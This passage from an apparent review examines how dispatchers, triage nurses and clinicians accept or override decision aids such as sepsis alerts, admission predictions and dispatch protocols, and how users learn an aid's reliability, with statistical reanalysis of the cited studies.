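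This is a paradox only if the system performs well in difficult situations. In a complex event, a dispatcher may take over because the software lacks some of the facts, as in the example of the closed bridge. But the usage records would look the same if the system had been better than the dispatchers throughout. The abstract does not compare how well the software and the dispatchers chose vehicles in events of equal complexity, which would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

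The pattern is evidence against one version of the workload explanation, in which people rely more on a machine as the work gets harder. Some staff may object to this kind of advice on principle. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) reports that staff at a specialist dispatch hub were reluctant to have an algorithm suggest the dispatch itself.

Dispatchers were overruling automated advice years before machine learning arrived. Many services use the Medical Priority Dispatch System, a protocol that recommends a level of response based on the answers to scripted questions. A dispatcher who thinks a patient is worse than the answers imply can raise the level. In 2007, Clawson, Olola and colleagues used a year of records from the London Ambulance Service to test whether such patients really were worse. HMP Global Learning Network's *Dispatchers vs. MPDS; Unusual DNR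 Orders; 'Vertical' Response Times* (2007) summarised the study.

Clawson and colleagues compared patients whom dispatchers had moved up from one level, Charlie, to the next, Delta, with patients who had stayed at Charlie. Ambulance crews were no more likely to take the patients who had been moved up to hospital with lights and sirens (odds ratio 0.89). The result was similar for moves from Delta to Echo, the highest level (odds ratio 1.17). Clawson and colleagues concluded that the evidence contradicts the belief that dispatchers can sense when a patient needs more than the protocol recommends.

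The results are much too imprecise to support that conclusion, because they don't show whether dispatchers' overrides were accurate or inaccurate. The 95% interval around the odds ratio of 0.89 runs from 0.34 to 2.33, so the odds of an urgent journey could have been anywhere from about a third as high to more than twice as high for the patients whom dispatchers moved up. For cardiac arrest, the interval runs from 0 to 41.

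The researchers also had a stake in the result. Clawson, Olola and their co-authors describe themselves as the protocol's stewards in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025), a letter defending it against a different criticism. The stronger reading should therefore not be accepted without an independent study, though their stake is no reason to reject the data. They also examined only moves upwards, so their results don't show whether dispatchers can tell when a patient needs less than the protocol recommends.

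### Triage nurses and a prediction of admission

There is little evidence on agreement between nurses and algorithms in emergency departments, although these should be a good place to study it because a triage nurse sorts dozens of patients in a shift. In *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and describe the integration of these systems into nurses' work as poorly defined. Much of the literature compares the accuracy of models and nurses without letting the nurses see the model's answer.

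The largest example comes from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, where nurses predicted at triage whether each patient would be admitted, and researchers compared their predictions with a model's. The study included more than 500 nurses at seven hospitals and nearly 50,000 visits in two months, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%.

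These figures imply that about 196 of every 1,000 patients were admitted. The nurses correctly predicted about 127 of these admissions and wrongly predicted another 115. The model correctly predicted about 139 and wrongly predicted about 89.

Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve on the model alone, so the best weight on the nurse's opinion in the weighting formula was close to zero. This is surprising, because the nurse has seen the patient, and clinicians in the studies that Hong and colleagues reviewed thought that AI misses non-verbal cues. Perhaps such cues matter more for urgency than for admission, which also depends on the patient's age and illnesses, both of which are in the record. The combining method may also have been too crude to use what the nurses knew.

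If the result holds for individual nurses, a nurse who disagreed with this model about an admission would usually do best to defer to it. But the result is an average over 500 nurses, and some of them may do better to trust their own judgment. Experience does seem to improve triage without an algorithm. In *Risk factors for mis-triage between medical and surgical causes in emergency patients*, a study of patients with abdominal pain, each additional year a nurse had worked was associated with about 4% lower odds of sending the patient to the wrong specialty, or about a third lower over ten years. *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors* likewise found that nurses became more accurate with years of triage practice.

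Neither study followed the same nurses over time, so the senior nurses may have been more accurate because less able nurses had left. Still, if senior nurses are that much more accurate, they should rely on a triage model less than junior nurses do. The Mount Sinai researchers could test this by repeating their combination separately for new and long-serving nurses, since the published summaries include only the average.

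### Alerts for sepsis

The records of sepsis alerts are better, at least where the program stores the responses that clinicians choose to enter. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, studied two years of use in five American hospitals. TREWS is a machine-learning program that watches patients' records for signs of sepsis. When it raises an alert, a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, can open it, look at the analysis and enter whether the patient has sepsis. (The study is a preprint, and its authors published the final version in 2022 as *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*.)

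Clinicians entered a judgment for 89% of the 31,591 patient stays with an alert, and agreed that the patient had sepsis in 38% of these. Whether that rate of agreement is low depends on how often the alerts were right. Henry and colleagues later used the medical records to establish who had had sepsis, and their published counts are enough to calculate how often clinicians agreed and disagreed with correct and incorrect alerts.

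| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that clinicians judged | about 7,600 | about 20,700 |
| Clinician confirmed sepsis | 71% | about 25% |
| Clinician dismissed the alert | 29% | about 75% |

Clinicians accepted 71% of the right alerts and 25% of the wrong ones, a gap of 46 percentage points. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the gap for radiologists was 41 points. The larger gap here is as one might hope, since these clinicians could examine the patient and wait for a blood test. It is the best sign so far that people at work can tell an aid's good advice from its bad advice.

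The table probably overstates the clinicians' accuracy. A clinician who confirms an alert is likely to order antibiotics and more tests, which may make the patient's record look more like a case of sepsis to a researcher reading it later. But some dismissals counted as errors may have been correct at the time, if the patient developed sepsis afterwards.

Henry and colleagues also found that emergency department staff were 22% more likely than others to judge an alert within three hours, and so were clinicians who had recently dealt with another alert. When patients did have sepsis, both groups were less likely to dismiss the alert. In *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, staff in English hospitals similarly said that previous experience with an alert was one of the things that helped people use it well.

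This evidence concerns familiarity with the tool, and it goes against the idea that people grow warier of an algorithm as they see more of its mistakes. Around three-quarters of these alerts were false, so regular users had seen many mistakes. But clinicians who liked the program from the start may have used it more often, which would make them appear in the records as both recent and willing users, a possibility Henry and colleagues acknowledge. They also analysed dismissals only among patients who had sepsis. Recent users may have become better at recognising correct alerts, or they may have come to accept more alerts of every kind, and distinguishing the two would require data on how they responded to false alerts.

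Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient was very ill in other ways or lacked the usual symptoms of sepsis. Dispatchers similarly relied less on automatic assignment in complex events, though in their case we don't know whether the rejected advice was correct. Clinicians also dismissed more correct alerts in the evening and at night. Henry and colleagues suggest that on a busy shift, dismissing an alert may seem quicker than confirming it and completing the paperwork. If so, workload led clinicians to rely too little on the alerts.

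*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that in 2023 staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts from a rival program, the Epic Sepsis Model. The commentary attributes this to fatigue and workload as much as to the model's faults, and cautions that the two programs differ in too many ways to name a single cause. Acknowledging an alert is also different from entering a judgment on it. Even so, the gap between 13% and 89% is so large that the difference between the two systems must be many times larger than any plausible difference between juniors and seniors using the same one.

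Some clinicians appear to reject a tool when they don't know enough about it. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* surveyed doctors in training at a hospital system whose sepsis alert is linked to an electronic adviser. Of the 80 who knew of the alert, 23 did not know that they could open the adviser from it, and only nine had ever used the adviser, although novices are said to trust algorithms too much. Senior doctors, whom the survey did not include, may have known even less about the tool.

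### Comparing junior and senior staff

Neither dispatch trial reports results by dispatchers' experience, and Blomberg and colleagues do not separate nurses from paramedics. The abstracts of the vehicle assignment study and the London study mention no comparison by experience, although the London researchers object to "experience-based determinations" by dispatchers. The main results of the TREWS study cover department and recent use, but not grade or years in practice. Torlén Wennlund and colleagues observed in 2022 that few studies relate dispatching results to professional background, with or without an algorithm.

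The gap is partly a result of how researchers run these trials. They randomise calls or situations, so the same dispatcher handles some with advice and some without it. This design measures the tool's effect well without any record of who was on duty. It would also suit a comparison by experience, because each dispatcher would supply both an aided and an unaided result, so a difference in skill would not be mistaken for a difference in reliance.

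The Swedish records might be large enough for a first comparison of junior and senior dispatchers. If each group had handled half of the 660 situations with a mark, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points in how often they followed it. That calculation treats every decision as independent, which is optimistic because each centre has one ambulance dispatcher on duty and the whole staff may be small. A comparison of how well each group chose when to depart from the mark would use only about 126 departures, and the more interesting comparison, of departures from red marks, would use about 52.

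It is also unclear whose experience to count, because the dispatcher, who sees the mark, decides together with the nurse, who has spoken to the patient. A new dispatcher who overrules a red mark may be following the advice of a nurse with 20 years' practice.

The hospital sample is large, with 1,965 clinicians responding to TREWS alerts, but the effect of rank is hard to separate from other factors such as shift and department. Clinicians of all ranks dismiss more alerts at night, so if junior doctors work more nights, they will dismiss more correct alerts than their seniors for that reason alone. If seniors work mostly on the wards, they will respond more slowly than emergency staff, whatever they think of the program. A fair comparison would match juniors and seniors on the same shift in the same department and include false alerts as well as true ones.

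## Interviews and workplace observation

The Swedish trial recorded how often dispatchers overruled a red mark, but not why. Several researchers have interviewed or observed staff in dispatch centres and intensive care units and asked for their reasons. Most of the staff they spoke to used a fixed protocol or had never worked with a machine-learning aid, so their accounts are better evidence of how clinicians reach their decisions than of how they treat an algorithm's estimate.

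### Three decisions about each call

The Welsh ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. At its control centre, a critical care clinician and an experienced allocator search the calls for patients who need an intensive care team at the scene, and they send a team to about 15 incidents a day. For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, a researcher spent more than 50 hours there and about 50 more in meetings and discussions, then coded the staff's conversations over 22 hours of work. The staff had no algorithm, and the study aimed to find out where one might help.

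The researcher identified three main decisions, each based on more information than the one before.

| Decision | What the staff have to go on | Share of calls that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to view the call | One line in a list, with a code for the type of incident, a location, an approximate age and a few words of text | All |
| Whether to interrogate it, by seeking information from the scene | The call-taker's notes | Over half |
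| Whether to dispatch a team | The live call, or a conversation with someone at the scene | Less than 2% |

The list holds about 100 calls in a quiet period and up to 250 in a busy one, but the screen fits fewer than 50. Staff open fewer calls when they are busy, so a call may get a closer look on a quiet day. They also spoke to each other or to outside colleagues about every two minutes, most often to say which teams were free or which calls needed the same teams. In the busiest hour of one shift, they gave each other 22 such updates, 20 of them without being asked.

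### Why staff wanted to see the intermediate steps

An algorithm could in principle make all three decisions and show the staff a list of suggested dispatches. The staff disliked this idea. They thought they could review a suggestion properly only if they had seen the findings from the interrogation. They also wanted to know whether information came from a paramedic, a bystander or the patient.

Their request makes sense even for someone who thinks the algorithm is accurate. Suppose a caller reports a choking child and the clinician hears a baby crying. The clinician will ask whether the baby is the patient, because a child who can cry can breathe. If so, the clinician should lower their own estimate of the danger, but should lower the algorithm's estimate only if it has not already taken the crying into account. The clinician cannot tell whether it has from a bare suggestion to dispatch.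 The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had similar trouble with overlapping information.

Some objections were practical. The staff could ask a colleague to justify a judgment and get a short answer that they could challenge at once, but they expected an algorithm's answers to be wordy and hard to question. They also keep much of the important information in their heads or on paper, such as which hospital is short of space or which team has had equipment trouble since the start of the shift. They were reluctant partly because the algorithm would lack this information unless someone entered it all and kept it up to date.

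### A score for the decision to view

The researchers concluded that help with the decision to view a call was the most promising option, and they plan to add a simple score to the existing call list. The information for this decision is already in one system, and if the score is too high, staff lose only the time it takes to open the call. Staff could also give feedback on a few disagreements each shift, while feedback on the later decisions would take too long. The clinicians strongly preferred help with the decision to view.

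A score that is too low could be dangerous. According to the study, missing a patient who needs critical care is equally harmful at every stage. Clinicians can quickly correct a score that is too high by opening the call, but they may never open a call with a low score. Checking all the low scores would mean doing the work the score was supposed to save. The risk is probably greatest on busy days, when staff have the least time to look beyond the top scores.

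Call-takers could previously flag promising cases for the hub, but they flagged many unsuitable calls and missed many suitable ones, and the service eventually removed the function. Accurate flagging is hard because so few calls need a team. Correctly flagging 90% of the 15 suitable calls a day, and wrongly flagging only 5% of the others, would still produce about 99 unsuitable calls and 13 or 14 suitable ones.

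The new score's accuracy will also be hard to establish. Records show whether a team gave critical care at the scene, but a patient who dies before treatment starts counts as not having needed it. If no team went, the service's routine records seldom show whether one would have helped. The researchers therefore regard the hub staff's judgment as the best available standard. A score built on that judgment would probably repeat some of the staff's errors, and in the weighting formula, shared errors reduce the benefit of a second opinion.

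### Picturing a patient nobody can see

Dispatchers in Copenhagen described using remembered cases much as the memory explanation assumes. *Medical dispatchers’ perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls* (Møller, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with six nurses and five paramedics in 2016. When a caller reported chest pain, one nurse drew on the many such patients she had seen in an emergency department. A paramedic used his years of experience in an ambulance to picture the caller's home or the road accident.

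These memories came mostly from earlier jobs. The nurses had a median of 25 years in nursing but only about four and a half as dispatchers, and the paramedics had a median of 30 years in ambulance work but only about three as dispatchers. Some of them would count as near beginners if experience were measured by years in the dispatch centre.

Dispatchers can form a wrong picture of a patient over the telephone, and they need feedback to find out. One dispatcher in Copenhagen sometimes asked the physician in charge to look up a patient's record, then compared the vital signs and heart tracing with what the dispatcher had imagined. In Wales, the hub's clinicians spend most of their shifts treating patients in the field. They often mentioned cases there that had turned out very differently from what they expected, and they discussed with colleagues what had misled them. Such cases may help a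 clinician doubt a plausible but wrong estimate. But surprising cases are easy to remember, so a clinician may also come to expect them too often.

Dispatchers in Oslo had much less chance to learn in this way. Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024), in *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, interviewed 15 of them in 2022. The dispatchers rarely learned what had been wrong with a patient. The centre used to review some of each dispatcher's calls every year, but had recently stopped because of the workload and the need to train new staff. The dispatchers had a median of two years in the job. Unless they get more feedback, longer service may make them more confident but not much more accurate, as Kahneman and Klein warned.

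### Following a protocol against one's own judgment

The Oslo dispatchers used 39 cards that list symptoms from most to least urgent. The dispatcher works down a card until a symptom fits, and the card gives a priority. The cards are supposed to leave room for professional judgment, but many dispatchers followed them exactly, even when they thought the patient did not need an ambulance.

Fear of complaints was one reason dispatchers followed the protocol. One called it a "lifeline" because management accepted decisions that followed it. Another recalled a supervisor saying that nobody gets credit for not sending an ambulance. These dispatchers relied heavily on advice they did not always believe, so a questionnaire about trust would have been a poor guide to what they did.

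An earlier study at the same centre found that dispatchers identified 77% of strokes, but only 16% of the patients they suspected of having a stroke had one. The cardiac arrest alerts in the Copenhagen trial were right about as often, yet dispatchers seem to have ignored most of them. The comparison is rough, because the 16% reflects the dispatchers' judgment as well as the protocol. A likely reason for the difference is that the Oslo protocol was mandatory and protected dispatchers who followed it.

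In Oslo, responsibility made people follow advice, which complicates the explanation based on responsibility, since that predicts that people who answer for a decision will reject more advice. The effect presumably depends on which mistake people expect to be blamed for, so a senior doctor who answers for a whole team could become either more or less willing to follow an aid.

Time pressure had a similar effect. Norwegian rules require centres to answer 90% of emergency calls within 10 seconds, and the Oslo dispatchers kept calls short because others were waiting. They often had no time to ask about medical history and medication or to consult a colleague, so they lacked the information they needed to justify overruling the protocol. Jamtli and colleagues add that the centre took a median of only 55 seconds to assess the strokes it missed. Haste may have caused some of these misses, but a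 call that doesn't sound serious probably ends sooner anyway.

*The perspectives of Swedish registered nurses about managing difficult calls* (Holmström, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 24 nurses at three dispatch centres in 2018 and 2019. The centres use a rule-based aid developed in-house for nurses, and the same team published the nurses' views of it separately in 2020. The nurses generally found the aid helpful, but it sometimes had no entry for rare events, such as a drowning or an electric shock, and the nurse might never have handled such a case either.

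An aid and its user can both fail on the same unusual cases, such as ambulance trips on rare routes. A nurse can see when a rule-based aid has no entry for a problem, but a statistical model may show a score for a rare case that looks just like its score for a common one.

Some of the nurses found calls in which a patient's life was in immediate danger simple, because they only had to follow the protocol, while others found them hard and upsetting. The nurses had between 5 and 44 years of working experience, but Holmström and colleagues do not say whether those who found these calls simple were the more experienced ones.

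The review *Exploring the role of nurses in after-hours telephone services in regional areas* cites a study in which telephone nurses admitted using protocols selectively.

### What junior and senior staff ask for

Few interview studies give the seniority of the clinicians they quote. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) gives it for seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed each clinician a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's condition will trigger a hospital warning. For each of two patients, the prototype listed the main factors behind its prediction according to two methods, which did not fully agree.

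| Experience | People | Requests and views in the published quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 3 | Clear direction when there is too much information, a likely cause such as sepsis, little effort to use |
| 10–20 years | 4 | Confidence intervals, proof that the system outperforms clinicians in a similar hospital, a short explanation with colour coding |
| Over 20 years | 7 | Endorsement by clinicians with relevant expertise, changes in vital signs rather than routine facts, doubt about whether an explanation is needed |

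The quotations do not show how common each view was in each group. Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior clinicians benefit more from explanations and experienced ones need them less. Yet only two of the 14 participants said the need for an explanation depends on experience, and the published example comes from a senior nurse talking about juniors. Six said the need depends on how complex the patient or decision is.

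The junior doctor quoted does not sound credulous, and pointed out that many things besides the recorded observations affect a decision. The doctor also worried that teams would use the tool's output as a bargaining chip, because people trust data more than a colleague's intuition.

Six participants wanted to know how certain a prediction was or how it might be biased. The one quoted, a doctor with 10 to 20 years' experience, asked for confidence intervals as well as a score. The study does not break down the six by seniority, so we can't tell whether juniors or seniors wanted this information more. Such requests were more common here than in the sepsis experiment, perhaps because the interviewers asked directly about trust.

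Twelve participants said they would trust a system more if it agreed with their own thinking. This is risky because a system can correct a clinician's mistake only by disagreeing. Clinicians who trust it mainly when it agrees will gain reassurance but reject much of its useful advice. Four participants, however, said a plausible explanation could make them reconsider.

Most participants did not mind when the two methods gave different explanations, as long as the prediction was accurate. But every prediction they saw was accurate, so the interviews cannot show whether a convincing explanation would have led them to accept a false alert. The study's conclusion that explanations matter less as users gain experience with a tool is a forecast, because none of the participants had used an AI-based aid at work and nobody followed them over time.

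One senior doctor would trust the system to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or its dose. Similarly, the Welsh staff preferred help with viewing calls to help with dispatch. In both cases, clinicians would accept advice about where to look if they could still judge the patient for themselves before acting.

### Reasons people give and what they do

What people say about an aid can differ from how they use it, as Gaube and colleagues found with radiologists. In a Scottish study, *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses*, O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues (2007) surveyed nurses at a national telephone service about their attitudes to risk and obtained records of the decisions they made with the service's software. Researchers could use the same method to check whether nurses' stated trust in an algorithm matches how they use it.

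The samples are also small and partly self-selected. In Copenhagen, all 65 medical dispatchers were invited and 11 took part. The Welsh study covers one unusual service. Its observer had to sit too far away to read the screens, so the coded conversations can't be matched to what the screens showed.

Within these limits, the accounts from Copenhagen and Wales support the idea that experienced staff compare a new case with remembered ones. They do not show that this helps staff catch an algorithm's mistakes, because nobody gave the staff wrong advice. The Oslo interviews support the explanations based on workload and missing feedback, at least as descriptions of how dispatchers work. But they do not compare new and long-serving staff, so they can't show that workload or missing feedback causes a difference between the two groups.

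In the Welsh observations, hub staff constantly accepted information from each other but doubted what an algorithm could offer. This is some evidence against a general reluctance to take advice, but the comparison is unfair because the staff knew their colleagues and could only imagine the algorithm.

The interviews cannot test whether self-confidence explains the effect of experience, because they did not measure confidence and reliance on the same case. They also cannot test whether clinicians become averse to an algorithm after it makes errors, because that requires users who have seen one fail. The planned Welsh score could allow a test of this aversion if the hub recorded each disagreement, what the clinician found on opening the call, and whether that clinician ignored more of the score's correct suggestions afterwards.

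## How users learn a tool's reliability, and what training changes

When the Welsh hub adds a score to its call list, a clinician with 20 years in intensive care will know as little about the score's mistakes as a newly qualified colleague. Both will have to learn how reliable it is, either from patients' outcomes or by comparing its advice with their own judgment.

The comparison works only for people who are good at the task. The table shows how often the user and the aid would agree on a question with two possible answers if they made their mistakes independently.

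| | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right 90% of the time | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
| User right 60% of the time | 58% | 52% | 6 points |
| User who guesses | 50% | 50% | None |

An expert would soon notice that a poor aid disagreed with them more often than a good one did. A weaker user would hardly notice, and someone who guessed could use both aids for years without telling them apart. Skill at the job should therefore help people learn how reliable a tool is. It helps less if the user and the aid make the same mistakes, because their agreement on wrong answers will look like confirmation.

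### Learning with feedback and without it

People who cannot judge a tool's advice themselves need to be told the right answer to learn how reliable it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) first tested 123 students on questions about physics, probability and logic. Similar students had answered only 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant answered alone, discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and could then change their answers. In the first four discussions the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

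Across four experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each discussion sided with a chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, people sided with the always-right chatbot 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

Feedback can also teach people when to trust an aid. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 members of the public to predict whether an AI had answered correctly, based only on its stated confidence. After each of 50 rounds, participants learned whether the AI had been right. The table shows the share of their predictions that were correct.

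| AI's stated confidence | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant a right answer | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident. Among those who saw a reversed confidence signal, 44% failed to learn to adjust for it, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

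Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model. Let *c* be the AI's stated confidence and *v* the user's estimate of the chance that it is right. Then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where *b* is the user's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly the user responds to its confidence. After each round the user adjusts both, by more if the result was more surprising. People began with an average *b* of 0.60, which means that when the AI claimed to be 50% sure, they thought it was right about 65% of the time. Those who mastered the reversed signal ended with a negative *w*. Those who did not ended with a *w* near zero, so they had stopped paying attention to the AI's confidence without discovering how to use it.

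These conditions were good for learning. The AI was wrong half the time, which gave users many mistakes to learn from, and a perfect observer could have predicted 97% of the results from its confidence. Clinical aids rarely make mistakes this often or report confidence this informative.

### How slowly mistakes show at work

Suppose a triage nurse uses an aid that is wrong in 10% of cases, and hears the outcome in one case in five. After 100 uses, the nurse knows 20 outcomes and has probably seen about two mistakes, though there is a 12% chance of having seen none. Two mistakes in 20 are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 32%. To estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points, the nurse would need about 140 known outcomes, which would take about 700 uses.

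A busy triage nurse might learn a tool's reliability in a few months. The Swedish dispatchers had no such opportunity, because the computer assigned the mark fewer than 1,000 times in nearly four years, spread over all the dispatchers in two regions. Their fairly stable compliance is therefore unsurprising.

To judge an aid's reliability, a clinician also needs to know the outcomes of advice they rejected, which are harder to get. A dispatcher who is advised to send ambulance A but sends B will learn when B arrived, but not when A would have. In an invented example, an aid gives a clinician 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The clinician follows 60, of which 54 are right, and rejects 40, of which 26 are right. If the clinician learns only the outcomes of the advice they followed, the aid will seem to be right 90% of the time, and they will have no reason to suspect that 65% of their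 rejections were mistakes.

### Physicians who had an outcome for every case

The physicians in the invented-disease experiments believed the AI's false labels despite getting far more feedback than most clinicians do. In the second experiment, where the drug had no effect, they gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others.

The results the physicians saw were noisy but sufficient to judge the drug's effect. By these figures, an average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and 70% of each group recovered. Comparing the two recovery rates would have put the drug's effect at zero, give or take about 23 percentage points. The physicians' average effectiveness ratings for both groups were well above that range.

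Vinas and colleagues had run the same task in 2025 with anonymous internet users, who also mistakenly believed the labels and thought the useless drug worked. Medical training therefore gave no obvious protection. But these were separate studies, and only the physicians read that the labels came from an AI, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much training helped. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the others did.

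The physicians probably failed where Li and Steyvers's participants succeeded because they received a different kind of feedback. Li and Steyvers told participants whether the AI was right, whereas the physicians learned only whether each patient recovered. No single recovery can prove a label wrong, so the physicians had to compare treated with untreated patients under each label to find the error. In the second experiment, the physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated the drug as more effective for those patients (a correlation of 0.57), as one would expect if they were counting recoveries after treatment without considering how many patients recover without it.

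Most feedback on a risk score is indirect. If a model gives a patient a 30% risk of dying and the patient survives, the nurse has learned almost nothing about the model. To check the estimate, someone has to count how many died among hundreds of patients given the same estimate.

### Early successes and errors that nobody notices

A new user who sees an aid get its first cases right has little evidence that it is reliable. An aid that is wrong 10% of the time has a 35% chance of being right in all of the first ten cases with known outcomes, and one that is wrong 20% of the time still has an 11% chance. In the mammography experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct before the false ones began.

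In the model used by Li and Steyvers, a user who starts by thinking that an aid is 65% reliable would raise that estimate to about 76% after ten successes and lower it to 73% after one mistake, assuming an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both. So trust built by an early run of successes can still fall. But the nurse in the earlier example sees a mistake only about once in 50 uses, so these drops would be rare.

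Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, and began to rely on it less only after seeing it make mistakes. An early run of good advice may therefore do harm mainly by giving people no reason to lower their initial trust.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's estimates of an aid's reliability depend on how long they have used it and how easy its errors are to notice. It considers both the sensitivity and the calibration of these estimates. Someone who estimates a 90% reliable aid at 70% and an 80% reliable aid at 60% is sensitive to the difference but badly calibrated.

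A dispatcher knows within seconds that a program's cardiac arrest alert is wrong if the patient is talking, but has no particular reason to think about the program when it misses a real arrest. Suppose a program makes five false alarms and five misses in 100 cases, and the user notices four of the false alarms and one of the misses. The user will conclude that the program is 95% reliable, when it is actually 90% reliable, and that its main fault is raising too many alerts. This second belief may lead the user to ignore alerts while trusting the program when it raises none.

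What people have learned about a tool's reliability can also go out of date, for example when a supplier updates the model or a hospital starts to admit different patients. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses how 60 people responded when an aid that had been 75% or 90% reliable lost 5% or 10% of its reliability without warning, over periods of 20 to 100 trials.

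A modest decline in an aid's reliability is hard for users to detect. Suppose reliability falls from 90% to 85%, and a user who sees every outcome reports a problem if there are at least 15 errors in 100 cases. The user would miss the decline 46% of the time. If reliability had stayed at 90%, the user would still report a problem 7% of the time. The same rule would catch a fall to 80% in 92% of cases. Clinicians see far fewer outcomes than this, so a hospital needs to count errors itself rather than expect them to notice a modest decline.

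### Asking clinicians whether the advice is right

One simple remedy is to have clinicians judge the advice before they use it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. For each of 20 patients, the physicians had three minutes to read the patient's history and an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and then to name up to three diagnoses of their own. The AI's list contained the right diagnosis for ten of the 20 patients. Half of the physicians also had to say, for each patient, whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

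The physicians who answered the extra question named the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the question's true effect on accuracy could be anything from a drop of about 13 percentage points to a gain of 4. Those who answered the question judged the list correctly 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

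| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought it was on the list | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought it was not | 13 | 36 |

The physicians believed the list in 151 of 200 cases, although it was right in only 100. They accepted nearly two-thirds of the incorrect lists and seldom rejected a correct one. The exercise did not make them more sceptical. Afterwards they estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5% on average, compared with 45% among physicians who had not done it, although this difference was not significant either.

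Sakamoto and colleagues report that physicians who judged the list correctly were much more likely to diagnose the patient correctly (54.5% compared with 20.8%), and that this held after adjusting for how common the disease was and how typical its symptoms were. This does not establish that better-calibrated trust leads to better diagnoses, because the analysis did not adjust for whether the right diagnosis was on the list. The list included the right diagnosis in 71% of the cases that physicians judged correctly and 17% of those they misjudged. Doctors can more easily name a diagnosis that is printed in front of them, which could explain much of the difference.

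The exercise also gave the physicians no feedback on which of their judgments were right, so they had no more chance to learn than the people who talked to a chatbot and never saw the answers.

### Other ways to train users

A common suggestion is that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the aid's. They can later compare both with the outcomes and estimate the two error rates that the weighting formula needs. Someone who remembers only the final decision cannot estimate either rate properly. The effect on the current decision is less certain, since people who have committed themselves may be slow to change, and the one study of order in the review by Jackson and colleagues favoured showing the recommendation first. A hospital could ask for a first judgment in a sample of cases, which would provide the data without delaying every decision.

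There is little evidence so far that general education about AI helps clinicians. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which teaching clinicians about AI left their trust unchanged, and two others in which clinicians who knew more about AI performed no better, or worse, with the aid. Telling clinicians how well the particular aid performed raised their trust, but that is an improvement only if they had trusted it too little.

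Practice on past cases, including ones where the aid failed, looks more promising. Most participants in Li and Steyvers's study learned the signal, and all 50 rounds took about nine minutes. Trainers can include more failures than users would meet by chance, as long as they state the real error rate. Otherwise, users may think the aid fails as often at work as it did in the exercise. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists 50 examples, but the radiologists still gave the AI's evidence too little weight, so examples alone may not be enough.

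Large differences in reliability are also easier to learn through practice than small ones. In the Swedish trial, red marks were right more often than orange ones, but a dispatcher would need to review about 250 past marks of each colour to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would be quicker to tell the dispatcher how often each colour is right.

Outcome feedback made the clearest difference in the experiments with lay people, but none of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave clinicians feedback on how well they were using the aid. The only one to examine change over time found that clinicians followed treatment guidelines more closely as a two-week trial of an aid went on, which they could do without getting any better at spotting bad advice.

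A feedback system for dispatchers could be simple. Once a month, it could show each dispatcher a few of their own decisions, including some where they rejected the aid's advice, along with what the ambulance crew later found. It should choose these cases at random, because dispatchers who saw only the aid's worst failures would think it fails more often than it does.

### Long use and the loss of skill

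People who use an aid for a long time may get worse at working without it. Sánchez looked for evidence of this and found one direct study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI for finding polyps.

Before the introduction, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 such colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

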